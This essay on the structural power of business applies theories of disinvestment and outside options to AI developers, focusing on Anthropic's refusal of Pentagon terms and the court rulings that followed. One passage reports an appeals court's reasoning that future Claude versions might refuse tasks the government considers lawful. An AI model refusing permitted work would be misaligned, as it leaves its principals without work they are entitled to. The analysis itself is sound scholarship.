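Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, looked for this effect in tax data from 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. When business investment was low, governments tended to reduce the tax burden on companies, and they did so more in economic crises, when they also cut personal income taxes. These effects were in the direction Block and Lindblom would have predicted, but they were small, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors hold a veto.

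A defender of the theory could reply that Swank measured changes in taxes, while the veto mostly works by stopping governments from making proposals at all. A finance minister who never considers a high tax has no high tax to cut when investment falls. This is a fair reply, but the theory still lacks the support that a large effect would have given it. Many of these countries also restricted the movement of capital during those years, so the threat may have grown since.

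Hacker and Pierson, whose history of American pensions is discussed above, took a position between the two. They thought that the threat of disinvestment sets the agenda but does not determine the policy. A state that is losing factories has to respond, which crowds out plans for new pensions, but it might cut taxes, build roads, train workers or subsidise particular firms. Officials can't tell from investors' separate decisions to leave which of these to do, so the choice depends on lobbying, officials' beliefs and who is in power.

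Much of the research since the 2008 financial crisis has studied that choice. Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, names Pepper Culpepper, Cornelia Woll, Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor as the main contributors to this research. They hold that the structural power of business varies between firms and countries and depends on what officials believe, and that firms can use it deliberately. Culpepper and Raphael Reinke argue that banks which earn more of their profits abroad can more easily ignore a government's threats. Culpepper complained that the older scholarship, which stressed the state's dependence on capital, could not easily explain why business loses so often.

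Kalaitzake objects that this research no longer considers class. Researchers compare one bank bailout with another but do not ask why governments in every market economy stay within a range of policies that the owners of capital will accept. He distinguishes limits, which determine the options officials consider feasible, from selections, which determine the option they pick. He thinks the newer research explains selections well but that the older theory explains limits better.

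He also disputes that officials' beliefs always matter. He sorts cases by whether officials believe that capital will leave, and whether it does.

| | Officials believe the threat and offer concessions | Officials doubt the threat and go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital leaves | "Point of no return": Greece, 2009 to 2012 | "Automatic recoil": France under François Mitterrand, from 1981 |
| Capital stays | "Self-inflicted wound": austerity in Germany and the Netherlands, 2009 to 2010 | "Bluff call": British rules on bank capital after the crisis |

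Greece accepted austerity and the terms of its international lenders, but the interest rate on its ten-year bonds still stayed between 10% and 35% for two years. Investors wanted the government to cut spending but expected the cuts to push it deeper into debt, so no decision would have satisfied them. In France, Mitterrand nationalised companies and raised wages, but a wave of disinvestment forced him to retreat. Kalaitzake argues that officials' beliefs made little difference in these two cases. In Britain, by contrast, the Bank of England argued that banks with more capital would lend more, and the government imposed stricter rules despite the banks' warnings.

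Kalaitzake anticipates the objection that investors don't announce the point at which they will leave, and that this point may move. They might tolerate spending by a conservative government that they would punish under a socialist one, and careful timing or presentation might let a government call investors' bluff where it would otherwise have driven them away. He concedes that only research on particular cases can settle this.

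I find another problem harder to answer.

Kalaitzake argues that finance can lose some policy disputes without disproving the theory, so long as policy as a whole keeps the economy profitable for owners. This accounts for the defeats Culpepper pointed to, but it makes the theory consistent with both victories and defeats. The theory would be easier to test if its supporters specified its limits before a dispute began.

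### How much AI investment is at stake

*Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent more than $200 billion on data centres in 2024 and planned to spend well over $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, far more than the biggest oil and gas companies.

The effect on the American economy is smaller than these figures suggest, because most of the money goes on imports. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. He expects the buildout to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but he calls the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

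On those numbers, a president who scared off some of the construction would lose a fraction of 0.3% of GDP, far less than in the collapse Block describes. Share prices could matter as much as construction, since they account for about half of Furman's total. They also react within minutes to news of a law, and anyone with a pension fund could see a fall.

Jobs give AI firms less influence than they gave businesses in Lindblom's account, in which officials feared unemployment above all. Tan and Thelen point out that a finished data centre needs very few technicians. Tesla offered Brandenburg thousands of permanent jobs, whereas a town that attracts a data centre gets construction work, perhaps some tax revenue, and a large new user of electricity and water.

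Electricity supply also affects how much governments depend on AI firms' investment. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about double the 2025 figure, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable's report on the projections, adds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support. A regulator with more applicants than grid connections loses little if one withdraws, whereas a region with spare power and few applicants depends on investors in the way Lindblom described.

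AI developers can withhold less investment than their spending suggests. Anthropic is locked into most of its computing contracts, so it can't credibly threaten to stop spending if a legislature passes a safety law. Its suppliers, however, could still build the data centres somewhere else. The threat to move investment therefore comes mainly from cloud providers and the firms that finance construction.

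### A rule that Europe postponed

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing partly that it would reassure investors. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the duties until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive.

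This looks like Block's mechanism, but there are other explanations. The European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the rules. The Commission tied the new dates to those standards, which explains why it chose these duties and not others. The American government was also attacking European digital rules at the time. The companies' letter was lobbying, which should have been unnecessary if fear of losing investment had been enough.

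The Commission's choice of which duties to postpone suggests that its main fear wasn't losing the frontier developers' investment. That fear would have given it more reason to delay the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it left those rules in force after they took effect in August 2025. The postponed duties fall on a much wider group, including many European firms that build or use AI products. A company also can't escape the Act by putting its data centre in another country, because the Act covers anyone who sells in the EU. Fear for Europe's own industry seems to have played a part in the delay, alongside the missing standards, but the evidence doesn't show how the Commission would have acted without that fear.

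Przeworski and Wallerstein's distinction makes the delay look like an odd way to attract investment. Companies that expect a costly rule in 2027 may hold back investment until then, so postponing the rule could make them hold back for longer. Repealing the rule, or applying it at once, would end the wait. The comparison is loose because, unlike the tax in their model, a safety rule costs money even for a company that reinvests all its profits. A delay can also help if companies use the time to prepare, or if they expect it to end in repeal.

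The United States case has a different weakness as evidence, because the Trump administration had its own reasons for a change that benefited the companies. Late in his term, President Biden ordered the government to make federal land available for data centres, with safeguards for AI safety. Tan and Thelen write that the Trump administration rolled back the conditions Biden had attached to state support, including security measures and a requirement to use renewable energy. The administration spoke of removing barriers to American leadership, but it also objected to Biden's policies on climate and regulation, and might well have dropped the conditions even if no company had cared about them.

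Officials may also value these companies for reasons other than their domestic investment. *Banks' Structural Power and States' Choices Over What Structurally Matters* (Massoc, 2021) found this in European banking, based on parliamentary debates in France, Germany and Spain from 2010 to 2020. Finance ministers of all parties defended their big banks mainly as a source of national power in global markets, while members of parliament talked much more about credit for local firms. When France and Germany introduced a special tax on banks in the early 2010s, both finance ministries preferred a design that fell on lending to small businesses and spared the banks' market trading. The French ministry got the design it wanted, but the German parliament changed its ministry's preferred design.

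Massoc's argument can help tell the motives apart for AI. A government that only wants investment should welcome foreign and domestic companies' data centres equally, while one that wants power abroad should favour its own companies, even when they build in other countries. American policy looks closer to the second motive. Tan and Thelen describe Washington helping American firms to build at home and in allied countries while using export controls against Chinese competitors. Europe has plenty of American data centres, yet many of its governments now regard their reliance on American cloud firms as a weakness and are paying for alternatives.

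### After the money is spent

A company's threat to leave loses much of its force once it has built something it can't move. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), thinking mainly of mines and oil wells. A government that wants a mine offers generous terms because the company can go elsewhere. Once the mine is running and the company has sunk its money, the government has less to fear and demands higher taxes or a share of ownership.

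Suppose that a data centre costs $2.4 billion, roughly the average for five that Amazon built in Oregon, and will earn $3 billion over its life after running costs. Before construction, the company will reject any deal that taxes it more than $0.6 billion. After construction, the $2.4 billion is already spent. If closing the site and selling the chips would bring in $1 billion, the company does better to stay open under any tax below $2 billion. The earnings and resale value are invented, but they illustrate Vernon's point that a company will accept worse terms once it has made its investment.

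Similarly, the owner in the two-period example cut her investment because she expected the government to tax her once she had committed her money. A government that exploits one company's sunk investment may deter other companies from investing, so how far it goes depends on how much more investment it wants.

Data centres differ from mines in ways that help the companies. The chips are usually the most expensive part, and the owner can ship them to another site, at a cost. New generations of chips also arrive every few years, so a data centre needs fresh investment to stay competitive, which the company can withhold. The bargain still shifts towards governments, because the building, the land and the power supply stay where they are, but it probably shifts more slowly than it did for copper or oil.

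Tan and Thelen think this has already changed the politics of the technology industry. Earlier internet companies owned few physical assets and could move operations to places with lower taxes or lighter rules. The cloud companies now have buildings, land and power plants in particular places, which gives governments more leverage over them. According to Tan and Thelen, the companies have responded by seeking an alliance with the state instead of avoiding it. Tan and Thelen see this as one neglected reason why so many technology executives warmed to Donald Trump, though they don't reject the usual explanations, such as fear of reprisals and anger at the Biden administration's policies.

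This account fits Amazon, Microsoft and Google best. It is less convincing for one of its own examples, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who publicly opposed Trump in 2017 and later ended up on his side. OpenAI rents almost all its compute, so it had few immovable assets to protect. But it needed other companies to build data centres very quickly, and those companies needed permits and electricity. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with Washington because of the data centres it hoped to use, before anyone had invested in them.

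## When a firm can refuse a government's terms

A company that can't move its data centres can still refuse a government's terms if it can do without that government's business and goodwill. *Structural power and bank bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) studies such refusals during the 2008 bank rescues. Culpepper and Reinke argue that earlier scholars failed to distinguish the source of business power from whether a company has to do anything to use it.

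| | Used deliberately | Works automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental power | Lobbying organisations; campaign contributions | Officials who already favour business; officials who hope for a job in the industry |
| Structural power | An outside option | Disinvestment |

Lindblom and Block described the mechanism of disinvestment. An outside option, by contrast, is what a party can fall back on if it refuses a deal, and it has no effect until a company's leaders say no. Culpepper and Reinke still class it as structural because it comes from the company's market position. They compare it to a strong poker hand, which wins even if the player has a poor poker face.

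A company has an outside option if it earns enough elsewhere to withstand whatever its regulator does, even if it never threatens to leave the country. Culpepper and Reinke therefore measure a bank's outside option by the share of its revenue that it earns abroad, beyond the regulator's reach.

### The bank rescues of 2008

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the American and British governments wanted to put public money into all their large banks, including the healthy ones. Weak banks had to accept it, because they would have collapsed without help. Healthy banks did not want the state as a shareholder or the stigma of a bailout.

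The American government got its way, and the nine largest banks took $125 billion. In Britain only the two weakest, RBS and Lloyds/HBOS, took state capital, about $111 billion in all, while HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered stayed out. Their refusal cost British taxpayers money. The American government had also taken warrants, which let it buy shares later at their September 2008 price. As the banks recovered, the warrants brought in more than $4 billion, $3 billion of it from Wells Fargo, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs, which had not needed the capital.

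Judging by share prices, HSBC was no healthier than JP Morgan or Wells Fargo, so better health doesn't seem to explain why it could refuse the government's terms. By October 2008 HSBC had lost 14% of its market value since the start of 2007, compared with 13% for JP Morgan and 7% for Wells Fargo. The three banks differed much more in where they did business. HSBC made only about a fifth of its profits in Britain, less than it made in Hong Kong, while JP Morgan earned 75% of its income in the United States and Wells Fargo operated only there.

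Culpepper and Reinke used memoirs, phone logs and interviews with policymakers to trace how this affected the negotiations. On 13 October 2008, US Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson called in the heads of the nine banks. When the chief executive of Wells Fargo objected to bailing out the others, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and warned that they would call the next day to declare the bank short of capital. It would then be unable to raise money privately, he said. Wells Fargo took the government's money.

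British officials could make no comparable threat. One adviser recalled that HSBC had promised to take the government to court if it tried to impose its terms. HSBC also sent the head of its British business, rather than its chief executive, to meetings with the finance minister.

If lobbying had decided the outcome, we would expect the opposite result, since American banks spent more on politics and had much more frequent access to the Treasury. The price of the British capital, a 12% dividend against 5% in the United States, doesn't explain HSBC's refusal, because the American warrants made the overall cost to a healthy bank similar. Barclays avoided state capital despite relying heavily on the British market, but it was weak and kept the option of state money open until it found investors in the Gulf. Culpepper and Reinke think Barclays would have had to accept state capital if HSBC had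 not refused first.

The interviews leave room for a legal explanation that doesn't depend on HSBC's revenue. A British minister said that the government had no legal power to buy into a healthy bank. Culpepper and Reinke reply that American banks could have gone to court too, and that only a bank with little to fear from its regulator would do so. This is a good reply, but the officials they interviewed had a motive to stress their lack of powers, since they were explaining why they had not got what they wanted.

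France and Germany, which were outside the original comparison, give some support to the argument. Deutsche Bank, which earned 27% of its income in Germany, publicly rejected state capital, and the German rescue became a voluntary scheme for the weakest banks. In France, the healthy Crédit Mutuel earned 94% of its income at home and accepted state capital along with the other five big banks. By 2013, taxpayers had gained an estimated $1 billion in France and lost an estimated $55 billion in Germany. The gap is weaker evidence about bargaining than it seems, because the size of the German loss also reflects how bad the rescued banks' assets were.

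### The rule

Culpepper and Reinke make their case in words, but a short inequality captures it. Let *d* be the value of the deal to the company, *c* the cost of accepting the government's terms, and *p* the loss the state can impose on a company that refuses. Accepting leaves the company with *d* − *c*, and refusing leaves it with −*p*. It should therefore refuse when:

c > d + p

The state can only take away revenue within its reach. If *R* is the company's revenue and *s* is the share the state can reach, *p* can't exceed *s* × *R*.

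The table applies the rule to five banks, using the income shares that Culpepper and Reinke took from annual reports. It gives each bank an income of 100. State capital is worth nothing to a healthy bank, so *d* is zero. The table also assumes, using invented figures, that the regulator can destroy half of what a bank earns at home and that accepting state capital costs the bank 20.

| Bank | Share of income earned at home | Loss the regulator can impose (*p*) | The rule predicts | The bank |
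|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 22% | 11 | Refusal | Refused |
| Deutsche Bank | 27% | 13.5 | Refusal | Refused |
| BNP Paribas | 47% | 23.5 | Acceptance | Accepted |
| JP Morgan | 75% | 37.5 | Acceptance | Accepted |
| Wells Fargo | 100% | 50 | Acceptance | Accepted |

The rule classifies all five banks correctly at any cost between 13.5 and 23.5, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 20. But at a cost of 25 it would wrongly predict that BNP Paribas refused. With only five banks, we can say only that the dividing line lies between home shares of 27% and 47%.

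One objection to the theory is that officials should see a company's outside option in advance and offer terms it will accept, so no company should ever refuse. Culpepper and Reinke answer that neither side knew enough for this to happen. British officials did not know HSBC would refuse until they asked.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic received a similar demand from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

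American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. In July 2025, with the limits in place, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

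That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

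Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. As Lin later noted, the two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

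Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and others had stopped using Claude or begun to phase it out. Anthropic promised to go to court and said that no punishment would change its position on the two limits.

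Negotiations continued despite the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed it, the Pentagon official handling the talks sent Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close".

### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had acted under two procurement laws. The California case concerned a law that covers military information systems. The Washington, D.C., case concerned a law that could lead to a wider ban across the civilian government after an interagency review, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report. No American company had publicly received such a designation before.

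In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system. Beyond a four-page memorandum, the government had offered little reason to fear that Anthropic would do this. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

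The Pentagon's supporters thought this overlooked the main issue. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

The appeals court in Washington came closer to that view. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined to suspend the designation in April, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that future versions would refuse tasks it considered lawful, whatever Anthropic's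 motives. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has overturned pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

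### Putting numbers on Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic earned nearly two-thirds of its 2025 revenue of about $4.6 billion in the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) put nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude outside the country. But most of the 2025 revenue came from usage fees, which brought in about $3.8 billion, compared with $789 million from subscriptions. Popularity abroad gives a company little protection if its paying customers are at home.

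By Culpepper and Reinke's measure, Anthropic was close to JP Morgan and would have been expected to accept the government's terms. Any cost that sorts the five banks correctly also predicts that a company with a home share of two-thirds would accept.

The prediction changes once *p* reflects what the government could do. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion (Fortune, 2026), or about $18.9 billion a year at that rate. If the American share was still two-thirds, about $12.6 billion of that annual total came from the United States. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of sanctions could cost it "multiple billions" in 2026, and the table uses $3 billion as an example.

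| What the government can cut off | Loss from refusing (*p*) | Anthropic should refuse if the terms cost it more than |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement only | Nothing further | $0.1 billion a year |
| Business with federal agencies and military contractors as well | $3 billion | $3.1 billion a year |
| All American revenue | $12.6 billion | $12.7 billion a year |

These figures somewhat overstate the stakes, because a company that loses a sale saves the cost of serving that customer. Anthropic was also short of compute, so it could sell some of the freed capacity to other customers.

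The dispute was largely about which row applied. A bank regulator supervises everything a bank does in the country and can threaten all of its domestic income. The Pentagon had only a buyer's powers, which normally fall in the first row. Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors would have gone well beyond the second row, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon. Those three companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express's account of the prospectus.

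The government soon retreated from that ban. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary.

A company should discount a threatened penalty by the chance that a court will block it. If Anthropic's directors had put the chance of a quick injunction at 60%, a threatened loss of $3 billion would have counted as $1.2 billion. HSBC's outside option was its business in Asia, while Anthropic's was largely its private customers at home and judges who could stop the government from frightening them away. A company's share of foreign revenue doesn't measure its domestic customers or the protection it can get from courts. It can also make the company look safer than it is, because a home government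 can block sales abroad, as Washington's export controls on Fable 5 did in June 2026.

### The commercial effect

Some of the damage was immediate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

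The company as a whole kept growing very quickly. Its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

The sanctions may still have hurt Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company can lose that much and still grow if demand is rising fast enough. The harshest measures also lasted only 27 days before Lin suspended them, so the revenue figures can't show what the full penalty would have done.

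### Why the case doesn't settle the theory

The rule can explain Anthropic's refusal only if we assume that *c*, the cost of accepting, was high enough. Anthropic argued that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. Its founders control the votes, and some of its staff presumably joined because of such commitments, so *c* may have been very high. But nobody has measured it, and if we infer a high *c* from the refusal itself, the rule will fit any decision the company could have made. Testing the rule would require an estimate of *c* from before the deadline, such as a forecast of how many researchers would resign if the company accepted.

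It is also unclear what triggered the penalty. The rule assumes that the state punishes refusal, but Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for speaking publicly and would probably have made a deal quietly. The government maintains that it acted because of the contract terms. If Lin is right, a private refusal might have cost Anthropic little more than the contract, and its public statements caused the rest of the loss. Lin also read a later filing as the government's concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. In that case *p* would have been the same whatever Anthropic decided, and the rule would reduce to comparing *c* with *d*. Anthropic could not have known this in February, when Hegseth had presented the penalty as conditional.

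A firm can refuse a government without having power over it. HSBC's refusal changed British policy because the government wanted every large bank in the scheme and could not replace HSBC. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for Claude and kept its limits, but it lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon got AI from other companies.

### The developers that accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". The two companies were of similar size, with Fortune reporting annualised revenue of more than $47 billion for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI, though the companies may calculate it differently. Both are American and sell to many of the same customers, so a difference in the government's power over their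 revenue probably doesn't explain why Anthropic refused and OpenAI accepted.

OpenAI may have cared less about the two limits, or trusted its safety layer to protect them. But it also faced a different choice because it came second. With Anthropic gone, the Pentagon needed a replacement quickly, which made the deal worth more to the supplier. OpenAI had also just watched the government try to cut a competitor off from every military contractor. In the rule's terms, both *d* and *p* had gone up, so a developer that valued the limits as much as Anthropic did might still have accepted.

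The sanctions may have had the same effect on companies outside the dispute. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without warning or a hearing. Those members have learned that refusing can bring penalties beyond the loss of a contract, and that a court may limit the damage. The next developer to refuse will also be easier to replace, because the Pentagon announced in June that it would no longer rely on a single AI provider.

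## Governments as customers of AI developers

By using several AI providers, the Pentagon reduces each one's power over it, since that power comes from being hard to replace. Lindblom and Block described a different mechanism, in which a government needs companies to invest, largely regardless of what they make. If an investor leaves, voters lose jobs and may punish the government. A government that buys AI needs the product itself, and would need it just as much if the developer employed nobody in the country. Losing the supplier may leave the state unable to do one of its own tasks, such as finding the weak points in its computer networks.

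### How a supplier gains power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how trade can give one country power over another. Both countries gain from trading, but the one that would lose more if the trade stopped has more reason to give way. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Bulgaria could not have found another buyer quickly, and Germany made itself harder to replace by paying more than world prices, which other buyers would not match.

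Shares of trade are a poor measure of dependence in AI contracts. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about 0.15% of the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it was a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. The government's dependence comes from what it uses the model for and how well another model could do the same work.

The sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) defines B's power over A as A's dependence on B. A depends on B more when A badly wants something B controls, and less when A can easily get it elsewhere. The weaker party can therefore restore the balance by wanting the thing less, finding another source, making the stronger party value the relationship more, or combining with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. The Pentagon has tried two of these on Anthropic, by signing up other suppliers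 and by attempting to ban dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which would have deprived Anthropic of many of its other customers.

The political economist Benjamin Braun studied a slower effect in *Central banking and the infrastructural power of finance* (2020). The European Central Bank steers interest rates by dealing in private markets, including the market for repos, in which a bank borrows by selling a bond and promising to buy it back. It needs these markets to work, so it has a reason to protect them. Its officials warned that a proposed European tax on financial transactions would harm the repo market. After the 2008 crisis, the central bank also backed a revival of securitisation, the packaging of loans into bonds, which had helped cause the crisis.

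Braun used the term "infrastructural power" for the influence that firms gain when a state needs their systems to carry out its own tasks. The banks he studied did not have to threaten anything to get it. An AI firm would have similar influence if a defence ministry argued within government against a safety rule because the rule would delay the next version of a model the ministry uses.

### A measure of dependence

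A simple formula puts Emerson's two conditions together. Let *v* be the monthly value of the supplier's model to the government, *w* the monthly value of the next-best model, *m* the number of months affected, and *s* the cost of switching. If the supplier withdraws, the government loses:

L = m × (v − w) + s

The table uses invented numbers. The supplier's model is worth 100 a month, switching costs 60, and the disruption lasts 12 months.

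| Substitute | Loss |
|---|---|
| Worth 90 a month, available at once | 180 |
| Worth 50 a month, available at once | 660 |
| Worth 90 a month, available after two months | 360 |

A government should reject terms that cost it more than *L*. If a developer demanded terms that cost the government 200, the government would do better to switch in the first case and accept in the other two. In the last row, the substitute is equally good, but two months without any model cost 200, more than the whole loss in the first row. A second supplier that has already passed the security checks would remove that delay and probably some of the switching cost.

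The formula leaves out what the developer would lose by withdrawing. A threat to withdraw is more believable when that loss is small, and the Pentagon agreement was small enough for Anthropic to give up. Officials also have to guess the value of a model they have not yet tried, so their beliefs matter as much here as they do when a company threatens to move its investment abroad.

### What governments buy

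American defence and intelligence agencies use frontier models for tasks including intelligence analysis. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, the same maximum as Anthropic's. Actual spending may be much lower. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that the military relied heavily on Anthropic's models when it bombed Iran in 2026, even though the administration was trying to cut ties with the company.

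In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, announced that each agency could buy chatbots for office work from OpenAI or Anthropic for $1, or from Google for 47 cents. These offers resemble Germany's generous prices for Bulgarian crops, since the stronger party gives up money and the weaker one gets used to the arrangement. The companies may equally have wanted publicity, or a government customer that would reassure private ones.

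The British government also uses the models mostly for office work. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which runs largely on OpenAI's models, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to give ChatGPT to 2,500 of its staff. The government also built its own tools, called Humphrey, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the government paid for these models by use, through existing cloud contracts, so it could switch as better ones appeared.

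An organisation can become locked in to a provider even when good substitutes exist. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that a customer adapts its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one provider. He adds that several competing models may run on the same company's cloud, so a customer can change models and still depend on that company.

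The phase-out of Claude gives some evidence of how strong lock-in is. Civilian departments began dropping it within days, but after more than three months up to a third of the Pentagon's AI workflows had not moved. Nobody has published what the change cost or how much worse, if at all, the replacements were.

### How replaceable the models are

The next-best model usually comes from a rival developer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 and was closer to the leaders than Google had been since February. Three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. The order at the top changes often, so a government that switches supplier usually doesn't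 lose much capability for long.

Any AI developer that supplies a government could refuse a request or raise its prices. Open-weight models protect a government against this because it can run them on its own machines, and the developer can't take them back.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached 337 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open model appears.

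The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. That gap may matter more to the Pentagon, which would probably hesitate to build military systems on a Chinese model. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with the test. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading American models, while DeepSeek's own tests put it about two months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed in July that an earlier Kimi model was six months behind and thought that its benchmark scores overstated its ability.

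The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, performed like the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute also found that the open models cost far less to run.

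A government needs a lot of hardware to run the best open models itself, even if their prices are low. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that lists 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3. The best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored about 23 points below. A government that has not bought the machines would have to rent them from a cloud provider or accept a weaker model.

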